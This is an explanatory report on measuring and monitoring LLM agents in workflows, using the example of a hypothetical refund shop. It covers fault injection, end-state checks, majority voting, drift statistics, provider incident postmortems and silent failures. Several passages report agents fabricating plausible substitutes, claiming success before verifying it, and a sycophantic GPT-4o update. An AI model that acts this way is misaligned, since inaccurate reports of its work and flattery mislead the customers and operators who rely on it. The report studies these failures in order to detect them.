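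Roig studied single agents doing simpler office work. He read 900 traces by hand, 30 for each combination of three models (Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1) and ten scenarios involving files, spreadsheets and databases. Agents repeatedly guessed instead of checking. For example, one assumed what a database's columns were called, although it had a tool to look them up. Agents also replaced things they couldn't find with something plausible. In the shop, this could mean refunding the order of a customer with a similar name.

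Roig also found that irrelevant data misled agents, which drew it into their reasoning. One scenario supplies four spreadsheets, only one of which has the needed data, and another supplies six database tables, only three of which matter. This is a reason for the shop to fetch only the order in question and leave the customer's full history out of the prompt. Roig also reports malformed tool calls and endless repetition when tasks grew demanding.

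Model size explained little of this. Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), did only slightly better than Granite 4 Small, with 32 billion, in a few scenarios. Roig attributes DeepSeek V3.1's much better results to further training, since the older DeepSeek V3 has the same architecture and scored lower. He works for Kamiwaza, which created the test, and others need to confirm his categories because he was the only reader.

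### Breaking tools on purpose

Most agent tests assume that the tools work, but bug reports contain many failures of outside services. Testers can close part of this gap with fault injection, in which they deliberately break a tool or corrupt its data and observe what the agent does. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces the practice to Netflix, whose engineers caused failures in their running systems to see whether the service would keep working.

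In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) placed a program between agents and their tools. The program could alter a tool's answer, replace it with an error message, delay it or withhold it. To choose a realistic mix of faults, they analyzed 57,240 discussions from 1,774 public projects that provide tools for agents. In the resulting mix, 71% of faults were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or damaged content and 10% were delays or missing answers.

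The experiment used 25 tasks, two OpenAI models and three agent frameworks, with 1,350 runs in all. Faults reduced the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Yet 88% to 97% of the runs with faults still ended normally, depending on the model and framework. A company that monitored only crashes and timeouts would have missed most of this decline.

The larger model was no more tolerant of faults than the smaller one, but both come from the same family, so the result may not apply to others. The 60% drop partly reflects the mix of faults used. Of these, 91% were permanent, so retrying would not have helped, and even a perfect agent could not have completed some of the tasks. Iannillo and colleagues call it a stress test because public bug reports over-represent persistent faults. Another model scored the runs, and in 6% of those with faults it gave good marks to a plausible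 answer that was not supported by evidence from a tool. Such answers were nearly as common in runs without faults.

Rabanser and colleagues found a smaller effect. When they injected faults with a probability of 20%, most models did about as well as they did without faults. How long the faults lasted may explain part of the difference, since an agent can wait out a short interruption.

How well agents cope also depends on the kind of fault. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent configurations on twelve fault types, ten times each. With broken tools, agents passed an average of 8.6 to 10 out of 10 tests, depending on the fault. With bad data, they passed only 4.2 to 5.2. This agrees with Kaynar and colleagues' finding that partial data led to more fabrication than a plain refusal did. The shop should therefore include some fault tests with answers that look normal, such as an order with one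 item missing.

### Checking the end state

The result an agent leaves behind is better evidence of success than its closing message. Li, Ko and colleagues tested this on 79,853 failed Thinkingbox runs from 12 models. In 84.9% of them, the agent had ended the conversation properly. In 80.9%, it had also changed a record, as the task required, and in 67.2%, its last tool response was free of errors as well. A monitor that relied on these three signs would have accepted two-thirds of the failures. Comparing the databases showed that 77.6% of the failed runs left a wrong value in a record and 43.3% made a change nobody had asked for.

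An end-state check should come before anything depends on the result. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) made an airline's booking tool report success while leaving the reservation unchanged. An agent could discover the problem by rereading the reservation, but in some runs it did so only after telling the customer that the flight had been changed. Across all the fault types tested, there were 44 runs in which the agent relied on false information and also saw evidence against it. The evidence arrived before the agent first used the information in 17 of these runs and afterward in 27.

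These two groups need different remedies. When the evidence comes too late, the harness can require the agent to check the record again before replying. When the agent has already seen the evidence and ignores it, code outside the model has to make the comparison and block the reply. Sebin and colleagues likewise advise developers never to let a model grade its own work, and to require evidence such as a cleared alert before a run can end. They drew this advice from the traces and did not test it on the same 310 runs.

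End-state checks are easier in a benchmark than in a business, because the researchers know the correct final records in advance. A shop that uses a model to decide refunds doesn't know the right refund for a new case. Its code can confirm that the payment matches the model's decision and that no other order has changed. To find out whether the decision was right, the shop needs an independent answer, for example from an employee who reviews a random sample of cases without seeing the model's decisions.

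### Voting between runs

Running a task several times and taking the majority answer can remove random errors. If n runs each have an independent error probability p, and n is odd, the chance that most of them are wrong is

P(majority wrong) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With p = 5%, five runs reduce the error rate to about 0.12%. On the strength of such calculations, Patel and colleagues claim that 13 agents can reach 3.4 errors per million. They work for Lyzr, a company that sells agent software, and their main proof assumes independent errors.

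Voting doesn't remove errors that every run shares. Suppose that 2 of those 5 percentage points come from an outdated return policy that every run reads. Voting nearly eliminates the other errors, but the error rate stays just above 2%, however many runs the shop pays for. Voting can also lower accuracy on hard cases. If a model gets a yes-or-no decision right 40% of the time, a majority of five independent runs is right only 32% of the time.

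The Thinkingbox results suggest that such cases are common. Claude Opus 5 failed 106 of the 507 tasks in every one of its 20 runs, and GPT-6 Astra failed 147. More runs of the same model would be unlikely to solve these tasks. Most of them are solvable, though. There were only 31 tasks that Kimi-K3 never passed, so it must have passed at least 75 of Opus 5's 106 one or more times. Combining different models can therefore add correct answers, but a majority vote may still reject them, and every model will be wrong if the policy they all read is out of date.

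The voters should also work separately. In another forecasting case in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, agents criticized each other's answers and the group dropped a correct minority view. For actions with consequences, the shop should hold the vote before the tool call, so that five agents can each propose a refund but only one payment goes out.

### Newer models and the limits of benchmarks

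Failure rates from older models go out of date quickly. On the Thinkingbox insurance tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 8.3% of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 65.8%. The models in Roig's traces and in the IBM and Berkeley study are also older than the current ones, and most of the MAST traces are older still, so their percentages shouldn't guide decisions about a 2026 system. The failure modes they describe stay relevant longer, since current models still leave wrong records after appearing to finish normally. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models broke far fewer rules in simulated customer service, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

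Benchmarks contain mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a widely used customer-service test, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Accuracy was clearly higher on the corrected set. Simulated customers can also mislead an agent. An automated audit of 19,390 Thinkingbox customer messages flagged 6.3% for claims that the task's facts did not support, although human reviewers confirmed many fewer of those they checked.

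Real work differs from these tests in ways that could raise or lower failure rates. Thinkingbox customers cooperate and never change their minds, whereas the shop's customers may withdraw a request halfway through. An employee at a checkpoint may catch errors that a test counts as failures. Each test run starts from clean records, so a wrong entry cannot affect the next case. The rules and the model also stay the same throughout the tests.

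## Long-term measurement of deployed models: silent drift

A workflow that passes every test on its first day can become less accurate over the following months, even if its owner never touches the code. Such drift can reach the refund shop in three ways:

- The inputs change (data drift). The shop starts selling furniture, and customers write about missing parts and damaged deliveries, which the instructions barely mention.
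- The right answers change for the same inputs (concept drift), as when the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14.
- The provider changes the model (Vinay calls this version drift). An update makes the model more willing to agree with angry customers, although the emails and the policy are the same as before.

None of these changes raises an error, because the model still returns an order number and an amount in the right format, and the payment service still accepts the request. The shop can find the problem only by comparing today's cases with a reference, such as last year's inputs or independently established answers.

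### Comparing new inputs with old ones

The population stability index (PSI) measures how far the mix of inputs has moved. The shop sorts its requests into categories and compares each category's share now (actual) with its share in an earlier period (expected):

PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

Suppose 50% of last year's requests were about wrong sizes, 30% about damaged goods and 20% about late deliveries, and the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%. The three terms are 0.022, 0 and 0.041, so the PSI is about 0.06. Both factors in a term have the same sign, so a rise in one category can't cancel a fall in another. A new category has an expected share of zero, which makes the formula undefined, so the shop needs an "other" category from the start.

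A common rule of thumb treats a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large shift. These thresholds don't depend on the number of cases. With three categories and 2,800 requests a week, chance alone produces a PSI of about 0.0007 on average, so a PSI of 0.06 is certainly a real change. With 50 requests, chance alone produces about 0.04 on average, so 0.06 could be chance.

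The index measures change, which isn't always harmful. If the model handles emails about late deliveries as well as those about wrong sizes, a shift between the two does the shop no harm. The PSI also stays at zero if only the right answers change. After the cut to 14 days, for example, customers may send the same mix of emails as before while the model wrongly pays everyone who writes between day 15 and day 30.

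### Counting errors in weekly samples

To detect a change in the right answers, the shop needs labelled cases, where someone has independently established the correct decision. An employee could label a random sample every week. The sample has to be large enough to distinguish a real fall in accuracy from chance variation.

Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 95% to 90%. In a weekly sample of 100 cases, the expected number of errors rises from 5 to 10, but chance alone often moves the count by two or three. An alarm set at 10 or more errors goes off in about 3% of normal weeks and misses the fall in 45% of the weeks after it. In a sample of 400, the expected number rises from 20 to 40. An alarm set at 30 or more errors then goes off in about 2% of normal weeks and misses the fall in only 4% of the weeks after it. At three minutes per case, checking the larger sample takes an employee 20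 hours a week instead of 5.

Sequential tests get more out of small samples by adding up evidence from week to week. The best known is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the number of errors in week t, and k is a value between the normal count and the count the shop wants to detect. The sum S grows when errors exceed k, shrinks when they are below it, and never drops below zero. With k = 7 and an alarm at S = 6, three weeks with 9 errors each bring the sum to 2, 4 and 6. The alarm goes off in the third week, although no single week had 10 errors.

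The table compares three rules for samples of 100 cases, with delays counted from the week accuracy falls.

| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a fall to 90% | Average delay after a fall to 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more errors in a week | 35 weeks | 1.8 weeks | 3.6 weeks |
| 12 or more errors in a week | about 230 weeks | 3.4 weeks | 9.7 weeks |
| CUSUM with k = 7, alarm at 6 | about 230 weeks | 2.6 weeks | 5.5 weeks |

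At the same rate of false alarms, the CUSUM detects drift sooner than the 12-error rule, especially for the smaller fall. A lower alarm limit shortens the delay but causes more false alarms, and after enough of them employees may stop investigating alarms.

Companies have no accepted standard for making these choices. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reviews 87 papers and the results of three workshops for the US standards institute NIST. It lists drift detection among the unsolved problems and how often to monitor among the open questions.

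### Models that nobody changes

The broadest test of aging in fixed models predates the current use of language models. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, combined four standard prediction methods with 32 sets of data on weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. In 20,000 simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data and measured its error at a random later date. They expressed aging as a ratio:

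E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

MSE is the mean squared error, t₀ is the date of training, and dT is the model's age in days. A ratio of 2 means the error has doubled. Models got worse with age in 91% of the 128 combinations, but this figure is hard to interpret because Vela and colleagues don't say how large a decline counts as getting worse.

The ways the models degraded are more useful to know than the 91% figure. On one set of weather data, a neural network stayed accurate for about a year and then degraded abruptly, while a simpler linear model trained on the same data remained accurate. In other cases the typical error hardly changed but the worst errors grew, which a company tracking only its average error would have missed.

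The experiment by Vela and colleagues supports their advice that a company shouldn't rely on visible data drift to decide when to check a model, since some models stayed accurate through large shifts in the data while others failed on data that looked stable. But they go too far in concluding, partly because they had chosen data without abrupt changes, that drift in the data alone can't explain aging. A fixed model gives the same prediction for the same input, so its average error can rise only if the inputs or their relation to the outcome have changed.

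More recent clinical work on language models also found that performance varied over time. In *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures*, researchers trained models on radiology reports from 2017 and tested them on reports from 2018 to 2022, in overlapping 90-day windows. Over those years, the patients' ages, the share of fractures, and the reports' length and vocabulary all changed. The researchers scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed fractures and false positives. With standard training, a model with about 1 billion parameters averaged 0.615, with a standard deviation of 0.100 between windows, and one with about 4 billion averaged 0.871, with a standard deviation of 0.062.

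A different training method raised the smaller model's average to 0.750 and reduced its variation to 0.084. The choice of model and training therefore affects how steady a system's performance is, as Vela and colleagues also found. But performance can vary between windows without steadily declining, so a hospital that tested the smaller model only in one good quarter could have overestimated it even if there was no drift.

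### Models that the provider changes

Most companies rent a language model from a provider, which can replace it with a new version. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For the paper's first edition, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Headlines about the result included Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

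In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers in the original study were prime. When they tested 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". In their view, both versions were guessing, and only the guess had changed. They distinguished a model's capability, which comes from its long initial training, from its behavior, which providers often adjust afterward. They argued that the original study was evidence only of a change in behavior.

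The revised edition used 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's account of that version, which labelled almost every number composite. The March result fits their account less well, since a model that always answers "prime" would score 50%. The choice of composites may explain the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor left out those with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even and easy to recognize.

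A change in a model's behavior can damage a workflow as much as a loss of capability can. Chen and colleagues gave 50 easy programming problems to GPT-4 and ran its answers exactly as written. The share that worked fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the extra text removed, 70% of the June answers worked, compared with 52% in March, so the model had become better at these problems even though it was much less useful to programs that ran its output directly.

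Other tests also showed large changes between the March and June versions. When told to answer yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4 complied in 99.5% of cases in March and 0.5% in June, when it consistently capitalized the answer. The accuracy of a question-answering agent built on GPT-4 rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the agent's software couldn't read the March version's format. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that code may break when the underlying model's behavior changes.

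Repeated runs of one version help separate drift from randomness. GPT-3.5's answers to 27% of opinion survey questions changed between March and June. Two runs of the same version disagreed on only 2.8% of questions in March and 7.0% in June, so randomness can't explain most of the change.

Both GPT-4 versions were available under separate, dated names, so a company could have chosen when to switch. Drift is harder to notice when the name stays the same, and researchers have studied it by repeating the same questions for weeks or months. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks, both monthly and daily. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, most of the shifts were below 5%. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked OpenAI models for 18 months on one task, predicting an electronic property of materials. The size of one model's errors changed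 sharply within a day, which the researchers traced to a change OpenAI made to the service on 20 November 2024.

Two 2026 papers report changes in deployed models within a few months. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The model's name was the same, but the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used the most specific model name the provider offered and still found changes between June and August. One measured bias halved, a closely related one stayed exactly the same, and the model began to refuse two questions about veterinary cases. A single average over all questions could have hidden these changes.

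The time at which a model is tested can affect the result. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave GPT-4o the same physics task ten times every three hours for about three months, with the version, settings and prompt fixed. About 20% of the variance in its performance was periodic, consistent with daily and weekly rhythms. The study covers one model and one task, but the precaution it suggests is simple. If the shop always draws its audit sample on Monday morning, the results may reflect the time of the week as well as the model, so it should spread the sample over all hours of the week.

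Measuring drift between days requires a baseline for how much answers vary within a day. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked several chatbots to score political actions and proposals twice a day. For every model, scores from consecutive days differed more than scores from the same day, by 0.08 to 0.20 points for the actions. After 25 days, four of the tested configurations had drifted by 0.46 to 0.62 points. Switching models would have changed the scores more, since these configurations differed from other models by 0.67 to 0.88 points on the same day. The researchers collected the answers shortly before the US midterm elections and warn that the timing may have amplified the drift.

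These studies show that hosted models can change, but not how often the changes worsen performance on a typical business task. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that none of the earlier drift studies it reviews states the smallest change its method could detect. Without that figure, a finding of "no drift" has little value. For example, an audit of 100 cases that finds nothing unusual would be weak evidence against a fall of two percentage points.

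### What the providers' own tests missed

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that developers train such a model by scoring its answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

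The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it before the release seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it. By Sunday, two days after the release, usage data and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours.

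The refund shop could make the same mistake by judging a new model on customer ratings. Customers who receive too much money rarely complain, so the ratings might improve while the model overpays. The shop has to measure refund accuracy separately from customer satisfaction.

A model can also get worse when its provider changes only the machines and software that run it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults in August and September 2025:

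- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. After a routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally made very unlikely pieces of text likely, so that Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer.
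- In late August, new code for choosing the next piece of text exposed an old fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips. The system could then drop the most probable choice. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this fault, and Anthropic had removed it in the belief that it had solved the underlying problem.

Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic found the reports hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its tests hadn't detected the problem, partly because the model often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

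A fault like the routing error can be hard to detect from average accuracy. If accuracy fell from 95% to 75% on the affected requests, and these were 0.8% of the total, overall accuracy would drop by 0.16 percentage points. Detecting that drop reliably would take more than 100,000 labelled cases. Yet some users were harmed much more than the average, because the system tended to send a user's later requests to the same wrong server. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one misrouted message. A company can look for such concentrated harm by comparing error rates between customers or servers as well as over time.

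The latest such account is Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026. This time the problems came from changes to the product around the models, not from the models or the servers. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make Claude Code faster, then reversed this on 7 April after complaints. On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning on every later turn as well, so the agent continued to act with less and less record of its reasons until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, which reduced the quality of the code, and withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

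Anthropic knew about a loss only from the first change, because its tests had shown slightly weaker results at the lower setting. The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. The instruction on length passed weeks of internal testing. When Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a drop of 3%.

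Outsiders were arguing about the decline before Anthropic explained it. According to Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers*, Stella Laurenzo of the chip company AMD analyzed thousands of sessions and concluded that the model had reasoned less deeply since the start of the year. Others doubted the benchmark results that seemed to confirm a decline, because they came from different sets of tests. Anthropic's account supports the users' general complaint but doesn't fully explain Laurenzo's finding, since the earliest of the three changes dates from March.

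Vinay claims that users notice a loss of quality long before monitoring detects it, but offers no measurements. The providers' accounts are consistent with this claim but don't prove it. Companies have little reason to publish a long explanation of a fault that their tests caught before release, so these cases don't reveal how often tests succeed. They do show that a good average benchmark score is not enough reason to dismiss consistent complaints. Automated workflows may not generate such complaints, because often nobody reads their output closely.

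### Fixed versions and saved cases

The simplest protection against a provider's changes is version pinning, which means requesting a dated version of the model by its full name. The shop then decides when to move to a new one. But pinning doesn't stop changes to the servers and software that run the model, so a shop that had pinned Claude Sonnet 4 could still have been affected by the routing error. Providers also withdraw old versions. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that OpenAI kept its dated versions for only a few months. A company that runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own computers controls both the model and the software, but it has to maintain them itself. That control is one reason some teams keep old models running.

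Regression tests on saved cases can find changes that pinning doesn't prevent. The shop stores a few hundred past requests with their correct decisions. It reruns them whenever it changes the model, the prompt or a tool, and on a schedule even when it has changed nothing. Since the inputs and the correct answers stay the same, a lasting change in the results must come from the model, the provider's servers or the shop's own software.

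Organizations that deploy a model should compare its old and new results case by case. On a US medical exam, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points between two versions, while 12% of its answers changed. Up to 8% of the answers could therefore have gone from right to wrong, with 4% going from wrong to right.

Comparing individual cases also makes a small test more sensitive. Suppose the old version gets 285 of 300 saved cases right and the new one gets 275. If the shop compares only the totals, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Suppose the shop then compares the cases one by one and finds that the new version gets 12 wrong that the old one got right, and 2 right that the old one got wrong. If the two kinds of change were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time.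 The shop should first run the old version twice to learn how many answers change without an update.

Together, the three checks can point to the kind of drift:

| What changed | PSI on inputs | Saved cases | Audit of new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs | Rises if the categories capture the change | Same results | Accuracy falls if the new cases are harder |
| The right answers | No change | Same results until someone updates the saved answers | Accuracy falls |
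| The model or its servers | No change | Results may change | Accuracy may fall |

Saved cases can only reveal faults they trigger. A collection of short, single requests would not have found the Claude Code bug, which appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. The shop's saved cases should therefore include long correspondence, interrupted runs and rare types of refund. The shop should also test the whole workflow, including the code that reads the model's answer, because a new pair of formatting marks can break that code.

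A new version can still behave differently on live requests, so the shop can release it in stages, starting with a small share of cases. At 5% of 400 requests a day, collecting 100 cases for labelling would take five days. After the problems of spring 2026, Anthropic promised gradual releases, waiting periods and broader tests for any change that might reduce quality.

### Retraining and returning to an older version

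If the world has changed, leaving the model unchanged preserves its mistakes. Regular retraining could correct them, but Vela and colleagues say it requires a signal that retraining is due, a reliable automatic procedure and constant access to recent ground truth. Retraining can also make a model worse. The new version may fail on cases the old one handled well, settle on poor parameters, or differ because of the random numbers used at the start of training. For such reasons, many high-risk industries, including healthcare, have avoided automatic retraining.

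On the weather data, a neural network trained on three months showed stronger seasonal swings in its error than one trained on a full year. But a longer history contains more outdated cases. If the shop trains on decisions made before the policy change, the model will learn the 30-day rule again. Training on decisions that the model influenced also brings back the feedback loops described in research on model collapse.

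Many companies that use language models edit the prompt instead of retraining, which is faster. But one added line can damage seemingly unrelated work, as Anthropic's instruction on length did. A prompt edit therefore needs to be tested on the same saved cases as a new model.

Falling back to an older version limits the damage when an update fails. This works only if the older version is still available and the shop has kept the prompt, tool settings and the code that reads its output. OpenAI's rollback took about a day, even though the company had full control of the model. A fallback doesn't help when a new policy changes the right answers, because the older version follows the old policy. The shop also has to separately correct refunds that the faulty version has already paid.

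### When the right answer comes late or never

Audits, retraining and saved cases all depend on knowing the correct decision, but in many workflows people learn it late. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Suppose the shop learned of its wrong refunds only from payment disputes that take 60 days to settle. If accuracy fell to 90%, the CUSUM would need about 18 days of evidence, so the alarm would come after about 78 days. At 400 requests a day, the shop would have made about 1,560 more wrong decisions than usual, compared with about 360 if it had labels immediately.

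Some errors are never reported. A customer whose refund the model wrongly refuses may complain, but a customer who receives $480 instead of $48 probably won't. If the shop measures errors by counting complaints, it will miss the overpayments, and retraining the model on those complaints would make it refund even more.

Employees can supply labels within days, but those labels may be wrong if the employees' knowledge is out of date. A reviewer who hasn't heard about the 14-day rule will make the same mistake as the model, and the audit will show no fall in accuracy. Labels for the cases that matter can also be scarce. If 15% of requests come between day 15 and day 30, a random audit of 100 cases a week needs nearly seven weeks to collect 100 of them. The shop can shorten this by auditing extra cases from that period, as long as it excludes them from its estimate of overall accuracy.

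The shop doesn't need statistics to detect changes it makes itself, because it knows the date the return period changed. Whoever approves the new policy can be responsible for updating the model's instructions, the reviewers' guide and the answers to the saved cases before the policy takes effect.

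## Bug reports and incident records: errors that nobody sees

Drift affects many cases, so it eventually changes an average. An exception is a case or error that the workflow's normal path does not handle. It may affect a single customer and leave every average unchanged. Most evidence on exceptions comes from people who noticed one and described it in a public bug report or an incident record.

### How an exception becomes a silent failure

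Suppose a customer asks the refund shop for the $120 she paid for a jacket. An employee already gave her $120 in store credit by phone the day before. The workflow handles her email as follows:

1. The agent calls a tool that looks up earlier compensation for the order. The store-credit service is overloaded and doesn't answer in time.
2. The tool's programmer didn't want one slow service to crash the whole workflow, so the tool's code catches the timeout, writes a warning to a log and returns an empty list.
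3. The model reads the empty list as proof that the customer has received nothing, and approves the refund.
4. The payment goes through, the model writes a friendly reply, and the workflow marks the case as completed.

The shop has paid twice for one jacket, but its records show a successful run. The error occurred in step 2, because the tool returns the same empty list when there is no store credit and when it can't determine whether there is any.

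Outside services can hide errors in the same way. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* examined 15 public research APIs (interfaces that let programs request data). Eleven responded to at least one plausible mistake with a normal-looking answer. They ignored a misnamed filter, dropped a mistyped filter value, or cut a page of results short. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a service that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then presents as "the records".

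Sometimes a person sees an error but not its cause. In the assistant that Wu studied, an evening digest failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The backup model provider had refused the request because daytime jobs had used up the free quota. The provider's reply contained this explanation, but each of three software layers dropped part of it, so the final alert gave the owner nothing he could act on.

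### What public bug reports contain

Li and colleagues began their GitHub collection with about 7,000 search hits. Removing duplicates, ordinary software bugs and reports with too little detail left 995 reports, of which 467 contained usable failures. A language model split these 467 reports into single faults, and people checked the splits. This produced the 1,196 GitHub records, from 229 projects. The researchers labelled each of these records, and each of the 397 records from research papers, with one of 65 types.

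| Failure type | Share of GitHub records | Share of records from papers |
|---|---|---|
| An outside tool or service fails | 26.3% | 2.8% |
| The agent misuses a tool | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| The input has the wrong format | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| The agent misinterprets what it perceives | 1.0% | 8.6% |
| The agent plans badly | 0.7% | 8.1% |

To find out how reliable the labels were, a second person relabelled 150 of the GitHub failures and 80 of the records from papers without seeing the originals. Li and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

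κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of records on which the two people agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa for the type of failure was 0.65 on GitHub and 0.72 in the papers. The other labels, such as the stage of the workflow, scored between 0.61 and 0.79. If chance agreement on GitHub types is about 10%, which fits the shares in the table, a kappa of 0.65 means the two people chose the same type for roughly seven records in ten. That is too much disagreement to rank two types with similar shares, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 percentage points.

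The GitHub searches ended in May 2025 for three groups of search terms and in August 2025 for the fourth, so the shares describe older software. The list of types is less dated. Li and colleagues applied it to 69 failures from studies published up to September 2026, and 68 fitted an existing type.

Like other counts of reported failures, these shares are not failure rates, because a single bug report could supply several records and somebody had to notice a failure and decide to report it. Suppose failed tools and wrong decisions each spoil 100 runs, but developers report 40 of the tool failures and only 2 of the wrong decisions. The collection will then contain 20 times as many tool failures as wrong decisions. A crash leaves an error message that a developer can paste into a report, but nothing prompted anyone to report the shop's second payment for the jacket.

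The records are more useful for deciding where to look for a cause. The largest group on GitHub is 771 failures that occurred while an agent was carrying out an action. Li and colleagues attribute 61% of these to something outside the agent. They also inspected 50 cases and found a visible fix in 17, of which ten were for outside problems and seven for agent errors. Developers had fixed all ten outside problems outside the agent, and four of the seven agent errors in the agent itself. The sample of fixes is small, but a team that responds to every failed tool call by rewriting the prompt will probably often be working on the wrong part.

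A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers has more parts that can break. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 705 failures that users of the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models had reported before 23 April 2025. The program crashed in 61.1% of them. In 33.9% it kept running but worked incorrectly, mostly by producing garbled, repetitive or incomplete text. In the rest it froze or ran too slowly. About 45% of the failures came from problems in the surrounding hardware and software, such as incompatible versions of two programs.

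The same kind of fault could crash a program or silently make its output wrong. Yu and colleagues traced 229 failures to incompatible software. Of these, 149 crashed the program, and 67 left it running but producing faulty output.

Wrong output also made up a larger share of reports for a newer model, at 40.1% for Qwen2.5 compared with 20.8% for Qwen. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the software is maturing, because developers fix basic stability problems first. The share could have risen only because the number of crashes fell, so it doesn't show that wrong output became more frequent.

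### Twenty-two silent failures in one assistant

Incident records can include failures that never led to a public bug report. Wu's 22 cases come from a personal assistant that he runs on one Mac. The assistant has about 40 scheduled jobs, uses models from eight providers and sends him messages through WhatsApp and Discord. He wrote a full report on every incident between 9 April and 2 June 2026 in which the system failed while all its automatic indicators looked normal.

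In the most striking case, a malformed character in text from the web cut off a request to a language model, and the receiving program returned the error message "HTTP Error 400". The job's logging code sent such messages through the same channel as the job's results, so the next step stored the errors as findings. Another model, assigned to look for themes in this material, wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The assistant sent this analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" to its owner as a routine digest.

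Wu calls this behavior "fail-plausible" because the system turned an internal error into a believable false statement. Four of the 22 incidents were of this kind. In another, the model received a list of recent research papers related to its owner's project and announced that the project had released a new version. In the Hugging Face case, the most important repair changed a single command so that error messages went through a separate channel. Instructions not to invent facts were the last of several defenses, and Wu does not claim they would be enough alone.

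In the longest incident, a backup to an external disk kept failing for 60 days because the operating system denied the job access. The system also denied access to the programs Wu used to investigate, so they returned nothing, and the assistant's records listed this as normal. As with the store-credit tool, an empty result could mean that there was nothing to find or that the program had been unable to search.

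A person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the silent failures, although the system had 4,286 automated tests. This comparison is partly circular, since faults that the tests caught in time never became silent incidents. Wu also read the output more attentively than most users would. The finding still supports a habit he adopted of spending half an hour a week reading what the system produces, without changing any code.

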